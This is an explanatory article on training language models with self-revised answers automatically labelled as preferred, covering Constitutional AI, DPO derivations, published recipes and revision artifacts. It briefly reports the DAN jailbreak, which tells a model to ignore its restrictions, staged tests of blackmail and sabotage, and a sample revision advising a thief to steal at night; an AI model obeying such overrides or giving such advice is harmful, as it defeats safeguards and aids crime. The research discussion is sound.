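# Training on Self-Revised Answers That Are Automatically Labelled as Preferred

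## Background: self-revision and preference training

Self-revision is a way of making training data in which a language model edits its own answers. The model writes a *draft* answer to a prompt, then a *critique* of the draft against a written instruction, and then a *revision* of the draft. Each instruction, such as "remove illegal advice", is a *principle*, and a set of principles is a *constitution*. The method is appealing partly because a few pages of instructions replace tens of thousands of human judgements. People can also read the instructions, which nobody can usefully do with tens of thousands of labels.

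A developer can train a model to imitate a revision, or pair the revision with its draft and train a model to prefer one over the other. The second use requires a label marking the better answer. In some recipes, a person or a model compares the two texts and chooses the label (a *judged label*). Others skip the comparison and always mark the revision as better (an *automatic label*). An automatic label is correct as often as revising improves the answer.

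### One cycle of critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the form of the cycle that later recipes copy. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and started with a model previously trained only to be helpful, so it also complied with harmful requests.

In the researchers' worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a fixed prompt to identify specific ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. It writes in its critique that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second fixed prompt instructs it to rewrite the response without any such content. In the revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy,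 strongly advises against it and warns the user of legal trouble.

A principle in this scheme is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of these pairs in what they describe as an ad hoc way. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general, but a few are narrower, such as one about whether the answer suits young children and one about what a sensitive friend or therapist would say.

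In the final step, the researchers removed the draft, the critique and both requests, and attached the revision directly to the user's question. The result looks like an ordinary exchange in which the model gave the better answer straight away. The training data therefore contains no critiques or principles.

The revised exchange has the same format as the original, so the cycle can be repeated on it with a newly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran the cycle four times per prompt. After reading samples, they judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later revisions was harder to see. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so they added worked examples of both to its context.

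### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference training needs two answers per prompt, whereas imitation needs only one. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Usually, a model answers the same prompt twice and a human labeller picks the answer they prefer. If the two answers are a draft and its revision, the pair is a *revision pair*.

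A pick gives an order and nothing more. It does not reveal how much better the chosen answer is, or whether another labeller would have agreed. To learn from picks, one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$. Let $\Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$ be the lead of answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is then

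$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference in reward matters. Two equally good answers each win half the time. A lead of one unit gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three units gives it 95%. No finite lead makes the outcome certain, so an occasional pick of the worse answer is something the model expects to find in the data.

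The classic way to use such data has two steps. First, a developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ are the adjustable parameters. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen answer $y_w$ above that of the rejected answer $y_l$. Second, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. When the labels come from humans, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

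Models can also label preferences. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data from models performs about as well as human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### The two stages of Constitutional AI

The original Constitutional AI used both kinds of training, imitation first and preferences second, and it kept the revisions strictly to the first.

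For the first stage, Bai and colleagues gathered 182,831 "red-team" prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the other 140,335. With four revisions per prompt, there were 731,324 revisions in total. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model to reproduce revised answers, though they mention only the final revisions in the introduction and the revisions from every step in the methods section. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 prompts that people had written. This stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give a high probability to a target text. It involves no rejected answers, and the drafts are not used again.

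In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each red-team prompt. A separate *feedback model*, typically a pretrained language model without further training, received the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them. The principles came from a second set of 16, worded for comparison; one is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options as the label. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the combined data and used reinforcement learning against its scores to produce the final assistant.

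Bai and colleagues did not use the automatic label in this procedure, which never compared a draft with its own revision. The same model generated both answers in each pair from the same prompt, with no critique in the context, and a judge then evaluated the pair.

The researchers also used the feedback model's probabilities as training targets, so if it gave 60% to option (A), the target was 60%. These soft labels worked much better than rounding to 0 or 1. In a variant where the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because without this limit the trained models drifted towards more extreme responses. Automatically labelling the revised answer as preferred sets the target at 100% for every pair.

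The second, judged stage made a large difference. Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation and found the first-stage model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harmlessness. They found the second-stage models less harmful than all three.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces this step with training directly on preference pairs. This made preference training easier for small teams.

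The derivation starts from the goal that the reinforcement learning step already had:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the model's answers to them. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because a reward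 model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a language model that moves too far can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

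$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best model for the reward $r$. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the probability of an answer differs between the model in training and the reference model. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

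$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs. Each term $\beta \log \rho(y)$ is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting remains and acts through the reference model.

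If the model in training begins as a copy of the reference model, both logarithms are zero at the start, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward is only about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. With a small $\beta$, the model's probabilities have to change a lot before the loss becomes small.

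The label only determines which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$ in this formula, so the standard loss cannot represent a 60% preference. Rafailov and colleagues had in mind data in which the reference model writes both answers and people compare them. The formula also accepts revision pairs with automatic labels, but these meet neither condition, since one answer comes from a model that was given a critique and nobody has compared the two.

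### Where the two uses of a revision ran together

Once DPO was available, a dataset of drafts and revisions looked like preference data that needed no further labelling. Hugging Face's tutorial *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used such a dataset this way. The team had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write drafts, critiques and revisions for about 42,600 red-team prompts, and split the results evenly. One half supplied targets for supervised fine-tuning. In the other half, the team labelled each revision as chosen and its draft as rejected, without using a judge. They then trained a different model, the base version of Mistral 7B, on both halves.

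The tutorial introduces the two datasets with the words "As suggested in the Anthropic paper". The paper did suggest the first, but not the second, in which revised answers are automatically labelled as preferred. The mistake is understandable, because the original method also had a preference stage and the same name covers both stages, but it wrongly attributes the automatic label to the paper. NVIDIA's *Constitutional AI* tutorial, which also builds on Mistral 7B, follows the 2022 order. It fine-tunes on revisions, samples several new answers per prompt from the tuned model, has a larger model (Mixtral-8x7B) judge them, and blends in human comparisons about helpfulness.

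### Constitutions in current training

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains its reasons. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) in the text. Claude models use it to write training documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which Claude still rewrites answers with the relevant section in view, but the rewrites are targets for supervised fine-tuning, as in 2022. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, compared with 1% when it was included. Where current research recipes go on to reinforcement learning, the constitution can also guide a judge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the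 reward comes from a Claude model that checks each answer against the written rules.

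## What the automatic label claims

An automatic label depends only on where a text came from. For a prompt $x$ with a draft $y_0$ and a revision $y_1$, it is the rule

$$y_w = y_1, \qquad y_l = y_0 \qquad \text{for every prompt.}$$

A judged label is the result of a comparison, $(y_w, y_l) = J(x, y_0, y_1)$, and the judge $J$ can prefer the draft or find no difference. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Constitutional AI with the small model Llama 3-8B and used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o expressed no preference. The automatic rule always labels the revision as preferred, so a developer could assign every label before the model writes any answers.

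Some other recipes also label answers by their origin, but with better justification, because they rely on a known gap in ability between two models. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a preference pair useful, describes datasets in which two models answer each prompt and the stronger model's answer is always labelled as preferred. In CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), GPT-4-turbo revises the answers of the much weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In self-revision, one model writes both answers, so any improvement has to come from the critique and the second attempt.

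*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar method that involves human annotators. They compared answers from two different models and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. They then improved the preferred answer, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it rewrite its own answer. Part of the data therefore ranks three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. As in self-revision with an automatic label, the edited answer is ranked first because of how it was produced. Unlike in self-revision, a person had read the original and decided what to improve, even when the model did the rewriting.

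The automatic label is safe to train on if it is certain that, in every pair, the revision follows the principle better than the draft, is no worse in other ways, and differs from the draft because of the principle. The first two recipes to use the label only partly tested these conditions.

### Two recipes from February 2024

Hugging Face first fine-tuned the model on revisions, mixed with general conversations to keep it useful, and then trained it with DPO on 21,300 pairs from other revisions. To measure safety, the team gave the models ten red-team prompts from outside the training data and counted how often each model avoided undesirable content. They repeated the test with a safety instruction before the prompt, with a jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now") that tells the model to ignore its restrictions, and with both. They also trained a second pair of models on sarcastic revisions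 to imitate xAI's Grok assistant.

| Training | No added prompt | Safety instruction | DAN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, then DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Fine-tuning on sarcastic revisions | 9/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Fine-tuning on sarcastic revisions, then DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Baseline: fine-tuning, then DPO, without constitutional data | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

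With the ordinary constitution, adding DPO changed none of the four scores. Two were already perfect and could not have risen, but the score under the DAN jailbreak also stayed the same, at 5 out of 10. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a real effect, since that score is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. Still, the test provides no evidence that the preference pairs taught the model anything beyond what it had learned by imitating revisions.

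The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a strong model grades answers to open-ended questions out of 10. Mixing 15% of the constitutional data into fine-tuning raised the score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. Hugging Face attributes the gain to the trained model picking up some helpfulness from the model that wrote the revisions, which was a good assistant. The DPO models' scores varied more, but there was no evidence of a significant drop.

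The sarcastic variant came from a small change to the constitution. One principle was rewritten so that the model would call out insensitivity sarcastically, and another so that it would reject criminal plans with a bit of humour. Here DPO did raise the safety scores, but in further testing the team found the DPO model "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the fine-tuned model instead. The model had learned the intended sarcasm and overdone it. The labels could not have corrected this, because they never marked a milder draft as preferred over a more sarcastic revision.

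Savings in time and computation help to explain why others copied the method. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros reused the data for a one-month course project. They call using one dataset for both training stages a "handy cheat", presumably because it saves computation.

The other recipe, from *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), has the narrower aim of making a model avoid any topic that its instructions forbid. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not bring up American ones. Merely naming a forbidden topic can make a model more likely to mention it, hence the pink elephants of the title. Direct Principle Feedback drops the stage in which a judge ranks answers and runs DPO on drafts and revisions.

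"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" used GPT-4 to list about 2,500 pairs of related topics, such as Nike and Adidas, with one topic in each pair forbidden. A 70-billion-parameter model, StableBeluga2, planned a conversation that would end with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden topic, then wrote it. The same model criticised the chatbot's last turn and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted topic. At first the plan stayed in the context during revision, and the revisions tended to keep the forbidden topic, so the researchers removed the plan.

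The researchers then discarded any conversation in which the chatbot had mentioned the topic too early, the draft of the last turn did not mention it, or the revision still did. The full dataset had 162,000 conversations. They used it to train two smaller models, OpenHermes 7B and 13B, which had written neither the drafts nor the revisions.

On held-out topics, the 13B model mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of its answers before training, despite an instruction to avoid it. After training, the rate was 15%, compared with 13% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. Without the instruction, the trained model still mentioned the topic in 34% of its answers, so it had learned to obey the instruction rather than to avoid these topics in general. GPT-4 graded the answers, and two of the researchers agreed with its grades on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200.

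This is good evidence that training on automatically labelled pairs can work, but weaker evidence about what the label contributes. Castricato and colleagues did not train a model to imitate the revisions alone, because the user brings up the forbidden topic in many of their conversations and they did not want a model to copy such exchanges. They also did not try judged labels on the pairs.

### Whether the revision follows the principle better

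*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states this condition as an inequality. If $R$ scores how well an answer is aligned with the constitution, critique and revision succeed only when the revised answer scores strictly higher than the original, $R(y_1) > R(y_0)$.

The best evidence that revisions are better than drafts comes from the original Constitutional AI experiments. Bai and colleagues scored both with a 52-billion-parameter preference model they had trained on human judgements of harmlessness. The average score rose with each of the four revisions. They warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end, which makes the later gains harder to trust than the first. The automatic label applies to each pair, and an average does not show how many revisions were worse than their drafts.

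Individual failures are easy to find. Hugging Face shows a critique that missed a clear violation in the draft, and advises developers to use worked examples, a good system prompt or post-processing, especially with small models. Its sarcastic dataset includes a reply to someone asking whether to steal from a convenience store in the morning or at night. The reply mocks the plan, then recommends the night because fewer people are around. If the draft was worse, the label is still correct, but the model learns to prefer an answer that helps a thief.

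The label can also be wrong when the reviser makes no mistake. Many recipes draw a principle at random for each prompt. If the draft contains instructions for theft and the principle concerns gender bias, a reviser that follows the principle perfectly may have nothing to change. The revision is still labelled as preferred, even though both answers follow the principle equally well.

Direct Principle Feedback largely avoids these problems because a program can check its principle, such as whether an answer mentions rugby. Castricato and colleagues compared the forbidden topic with the last turn using two measures of spelling distance and one of similarity in meaning. After filtering, nearly every remaining draft broke the principle and nearly every remaining revision followed it. A program had checked both answers, so the label was correct about the principle for almost the same reason a judged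 label would be. The drafts also came from conversations planned to end in a violation, so nearly all of them had something to fix.

A program can check whether a revision avoids a forbidden topic such as rugby, but no comparable test exists for a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer". Some later recipes still filter their data. For example, *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) removes invalid refinements before pairing a model's answers with the refined versions. A filter can guarantee only the property it tests, so a check for rugby would pass a revision that avoids the topic by saying nothing useful.

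### Whether the revision is no worse in other ways

A preference label covers the whole answer. If a revision is safer but vaguer than its draft, the label marks both changes as improvements.

Bai and colleagues found such a trade-off. Harmlessness scores rose with successive revisions, while scores from a second preference model, trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, fell. Scores from a third model, trained on both kinds of judgement, rose. Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended, since all of the prompts were red-team prompts and a good answer to a request for help with hacking is unhelpful to the person asking. The rise in the combined score suggests that the trade-off was worthwhile on average. On ordinary prompts there is less harm to remove, so the same loss of helpfulness would be harder to justify.

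In one example from Hugging Face's sarcastic dataset, revision made the answer worse without improving anything. The whole prompt is "Hispanic Word of the Day". The revised reply calls the user a language bot and bets that they do not know what it means to be Hispanic. The principle about insensitivity was supposed to prevent such remarks, and the instruction to be sarcastic seems to have produced this one.

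The available evidence on Direct Principle Feedback comes from the trained models, not the pairs. The 13B model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.28 to 6.09, while the 7B model's rose from 5.19 to 5.28. Both models' averages on four other standard tests rose slightly. Castricato and colleagues used a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep the models close to their starting points, and they stopped after one pass through the data. On the 7B model, that pass raised the rate of successful avoidance from 65.6% to 80.2%, and two more passes added only 2.6 points. Cautious training may therefore explain the small side effects as much as clean revisions do.

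### Whether the principle accounts for the difference

Even a revision that is better in every way can teach the wrong lesson, because it may differ from its draft in ways that have nothing to do with the principle. A little mathematics shows why this matters. For a given prompt, let $d(y)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$ as a draft and $v(y)$ the probability that it writes $y$ as a revision. Treat the two as independent draws, which is a simplification, since a revision depends on its draft. If a pair consists of texts $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the revision is

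$$\frac{v(a)\,d(b)}{v(a)\,d(b)+v(b)\,d(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{v(a)}{d(a)} - \log\frac{v(b)}{d(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\log\,(v(y)/d(y))$ as the reward. So the reward that best fits automatic labels measures how much more typical a text is of revisions than of drafts. The principle influences this reward only through its effect on the revisions, alongside everything else that affected them. With the same reward, the ideal result of DPO is

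$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{v(y)}{d(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, the ratio cancels and the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers. Fine-tuning on revisions has the same target, which may be one reason why DPO did not improve Hugging Face's safety scores. This case only roughly fits Hugging Face's experiment, because a different model wrote the rejected drafts.

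A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between revisions and drafts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. An answer twice as common among revisions as among drafts would then have its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, before normalisation. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula suggests how a preference for somewhat sarcastic revisions could produce a model that is too snarky.

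Revisions can differ from drafts in many ways besides how well they follow the principle. The model writes a draft with only the user's prompt in its context, but when it writes a revision, the context also includes the draft, a critique and a request to rewrite. Hugging Face found that revisions could open with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", and added worked examples to discourage them. Such an opening almost never occurs in a first draft, so a response that has one is almost certainly the one labelled as preferred.

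Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) took more care over this point in *RLCD*, a related method. They had a model answer each prompt twice, once with a hint to be harmless and once with a hint to be harmful, and automatically labelled the first answer as preferred. They worded the two hints as similarly as possible, often changing only one word, so that the answers would differ in harmfulness and little else. Self-revision does not produce its two answers from such closely matched instructions.

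Two results from Bai and colleagues also suggest that the specific principle may matter less than expected. Varying the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness of revisions, though this is weak evidence because many of the principles were near-duplicates. When models revised their answers without first writing a critique, large models did about as well, but small ones did worse. Both results are consistent with the idea that a large model asked to rewrite a harmful answer makes it generally milder, whichever fault the principle names.

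### Whether the label is certain

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer is preferred to another with probability $p$, its reward is higher by $\log\,(p/(1-p))$. This difference is 0.41 when $p$ is 0.6 and 1.39 when $p$ is 0.8, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

The effect on training is easiest to see by allowing the target to be any probability. If $m$ is the current lead of the revision over the draft, the loss on a pair is

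$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. Training widens the lead until $\sigma(m)$ equals $p$, where the slope is zero. If $p$ is 1, the slope never reaches zero. It does shrink, from 0.5 in size at the start to 0.2 at a lead of 1.39 and 0.01 at a lead of 4.60, so in practice the process slows down long before it goes to extremes.

In DPO, the lead is $\beta$ times a difference in log-probabilities. The table gives the factor by which the ratio of the revision's probability to its draft's must exceed the same ratio under the reference model.

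| Target probability | Lead in reward | Factor with $\beta = 0.5$ | Factor with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | about 9,800 | about $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

A factor of a million, spread evenly over the 200 tokens of a medium-length revision, is a gain of only about 7% per token. Training eventually stops pushing the factor higher if the target is 0.8, but not if it is 1.

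Bai and colleagues found that soft labels, which avoid this problem, worked better than hard ones. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% chance of being better were better about 80% of the time. When the feedback model reasoned in writing, limiting its probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The narrower range cuts the largest possible target lead from 1.39 to 0.41. These experiments used neither DPO nor revision pairs, but they give reason not to treat every label as certain, even when the judge has reasoned about each pair.

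Under DPO, any hard label has an unbounded target, even one chosen by a careful human. This problem is well known. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an argument that, when preferences are certain or nearly so, DPO overfits the data and neglects the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The argument comes from the work that introduced IPO (identity policy optimisation), an alternative that keeps the hard label but uses a squared loss with a finite target for the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this loss discourages the trained model's probability ratios from moving too far from those of the reference model.

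Automatic labels always mark the revision as preferred, so they lack the disagreement that limits how much a model can learn from any one feature of judged pairs. Suppose the revision adds a closing summary in 100 pairs, and readers would prefer the revision in 80 of them. Hard labels from those readers would favour the summary 80 times and count against it 20 times. A reward model that used only the summary would learn to score the revision 1.39 higher than the original. Automatic labels would favour the summary all 100 times, and a larger score difference would always fit them better, so no finite difference would fit best.

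A developer can also leave out doubtful pairs. For Llama 3, the training data included only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", the top two of four levels. An automatic label doesn't include a rating of strength, so a developer can't use it to identify doubtful pairs.

### Automatic and judged labels on the same pairs

The most direct test would train two models on the same revision pairs, one with automatic labels and the other with judged labels, and compare them. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes close by comparing repeated refinement with and without a judge. Without a judge, the fifth refinement beat the second in only 33% of comparisons. But the judge also decided when to stop refining, so the two procedures produced different texts as well as different labels.

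The closest experiment is in *RLCD*. Yang and colleagues labelled their pairs of answers to contrasting hints in two ways. One set of labels came from the hints. For the other, the language model that had written the answers compared them, using scoring prompts in the style of Constitutional AI. The researchers then trained a preference model on each set of labels and used it to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the final models on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines.

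When LLaMA-7B wrote and judged the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on automatic labels to the one trained on LLaMA-7B's judgements in 86.0% of comparisons for harmlessness, and in 76% to 89% across all the measures. When the larger LLaMA-30B did both jobs, automatic labels won only 54.6% of comparisons for harmlessness, 47.3% on the prompts that tested helpfulness and 36.4% for story outlines. Yang and colleagues conclude that the smaller model was better at producing a contrast on request than at recognising one afterwards, and that judging becomes a viable alternative as models grow.

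So an automatic label can be better than a judge's label if the judge is bad enough, and LLaMA-7B was a very bad judge. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained preference models on its judgements of ordinary pairs, in which both answers came from the same prompt. These models agreed with human harmlessness labels only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The preference model trained on automatic labels agreed 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. With LLaMA-30B, the figures were 45.7% and 55.9%. Judges have improved greatly since 2023, which weakens this argument for doing without them.

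The result also applies only partly to revision pairs. In *RLCD*, the rejected answer came from a hint to behave badly, which makes a large gap in quality likely. But *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that opposite prompts do not guarantee a better and a worse answer, because models misunderstand instructions and generate text partly at random. Its method therefore adds a score in which the model evaluates its own answers. In self-revision, the draft is usually the model's ordinary attempt. It may already be good, in which case revising it can improve it only a little and may make it worse.

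## When the model learns the style of revisions instead of the principle

Automatic labels reward every feature that is more common in revisions than in drafts. Some of these features appear because the reviser followed the principle, but others, called *revision artifacts*, appear only because a language model was rewriting something.

A feature of the revisions is an artifact if it would still appear when the model rewrites an answer that already follows the principle. By this test, a cheerful new sign-off is an artifact, but the removal of dangerous instructions is not, because such an answer has none to remove.

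*RATE* (2024) measures which attributes a reward model responds to. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, but it also changes grammar and tone. The method therefore compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that changes the attribute back, rather than with the original. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the unintended changes roughly cancel out. In a revision pair, only the revised answer has been through the rewriter, so these changes don't cancel out.

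### What rewriting adds

The crudest artifacts are leftover phrases, such as the "here is a revised response" openings that Hugging Face found. Some prompts require them. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that requires revised dialogue answers to start with "My revised response:". Anyone who trains on such output has to strip the opening from every answer.

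Moralising openings are harder to classify. In an example from Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI, a user asks which bank robbers were the most effective, and the draft lists John Dillinger and others. In its critique, the model finds nothing offensive in the draft but objects to the admiration that the question implies. The revision opens by stressing how serious crime is. The revision request asked for a polite response to any problematic assumptions, so this opening follows the instruction. The same kind of opening would be an artifact if the model also added it when revising a harmless answer about the history of banking.

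Reassurance ("you are valued") and repeated closings are other candidates, and both appear in trained models described below. Added length is a less reliable candidate. *CLEAR* (2025) found that language models rewriting argumentative texts shortened most collections, by about 5% to 37% on average, but lengthened one by about 40%. Whether rewriting adds length depends on the source text, so a developer has to measure it for each dataset.

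Changes in register are more consistent. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had models from three providers rewrite personal narratives. The rewrites had fewer function words and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice made the changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. That instruction is fairly close to asking for a rewrite with no purpose, so these features nearly pass the test for an artifact. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift towards formal, impersonal prose. Essays that people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

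These experiments used human writing. The shift is probably smaller when a model revises its own draft, because the draft is already in the register the model tends to use. In *Voice Under Revision*, informal Reddit posts changed more than recollections that were already formal. But a small shift can still matter if it goes the same way in every pair.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that a reward depends on two yes-or-no features of an answer. One is a revision marker, such as a stock closing line. The other is whether the answer follows the principle. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, with weights $w_m$ and $w_c$. If $\Delta m$ and $\Delta c$ are the differences between the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss on a pair is

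$$-\log \sigma\,(w_m\,\Delta m + w_c\,\Delta c).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on differences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO reduces to it when the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt. The only change is a factor of $\beta$, which affects both weights equally. The paper also shows that the first gradient on each weight is half the average difference in that feature, because $\sigma(0)$ is one half.

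Now let every revision contain the marker and no draft contain it. Let the revision follow the principle better than the draft in 80% of pairs, equally well in 12% and worse in 8%. With automatic labels, $\Delta m$ is 1 in every pair, and the sizes of the first gradients are

$$\text{marker: } \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.50, \qquad \text{principle: } \tfrac12\,(0.80 - 0.08) = 0.36.$$

The marker gets the stronger push, even though four revisions in five are real improvements.

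If a perfect judge instead relabels the same pairs and drops the ties, 88 of every 100 pairs remain, and the revision wins 80 and loses 8. The principle now agrees with the label every time, so its gradient rises to 0.50. The marker's gradient falls to $\tfrac12 \times (80-8)/88$, or about 0.41.

The gap between the two cases widens as training continues. Under automatic labels, the marker's weight grows without limit, as the closing summary's did in the earlier example. The principle's weight levels off, because in 8% of pairs the preferred answer follows the principle less well than the rejected one. Once the marker's weight is large, the pull of each pair is nearly proportional to $e^{-(w_m + w_c \Delta c)}$, and the opposing pulls on the principle's weight balance when $0.80\,e^{-w_c} = 0.08\,e^{w_c}$. This gives $w_c = \tfrac12 \ln 10$, or about 1.15. The same calculation applies to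 the judge's labels, with the two features swapped.

| | Automatic labels | Perfect judge, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient, marker | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| First gradient, principle | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Weight after long training, marker | no limit | 1.15 |
| Weight after long training, principle | 1.15 | no limit |

Even with the perfect judge, the marker still gets a positive weight, because better answers usually contain it. Judging makes the marker a side effect of training rather than the main thing the model learns.

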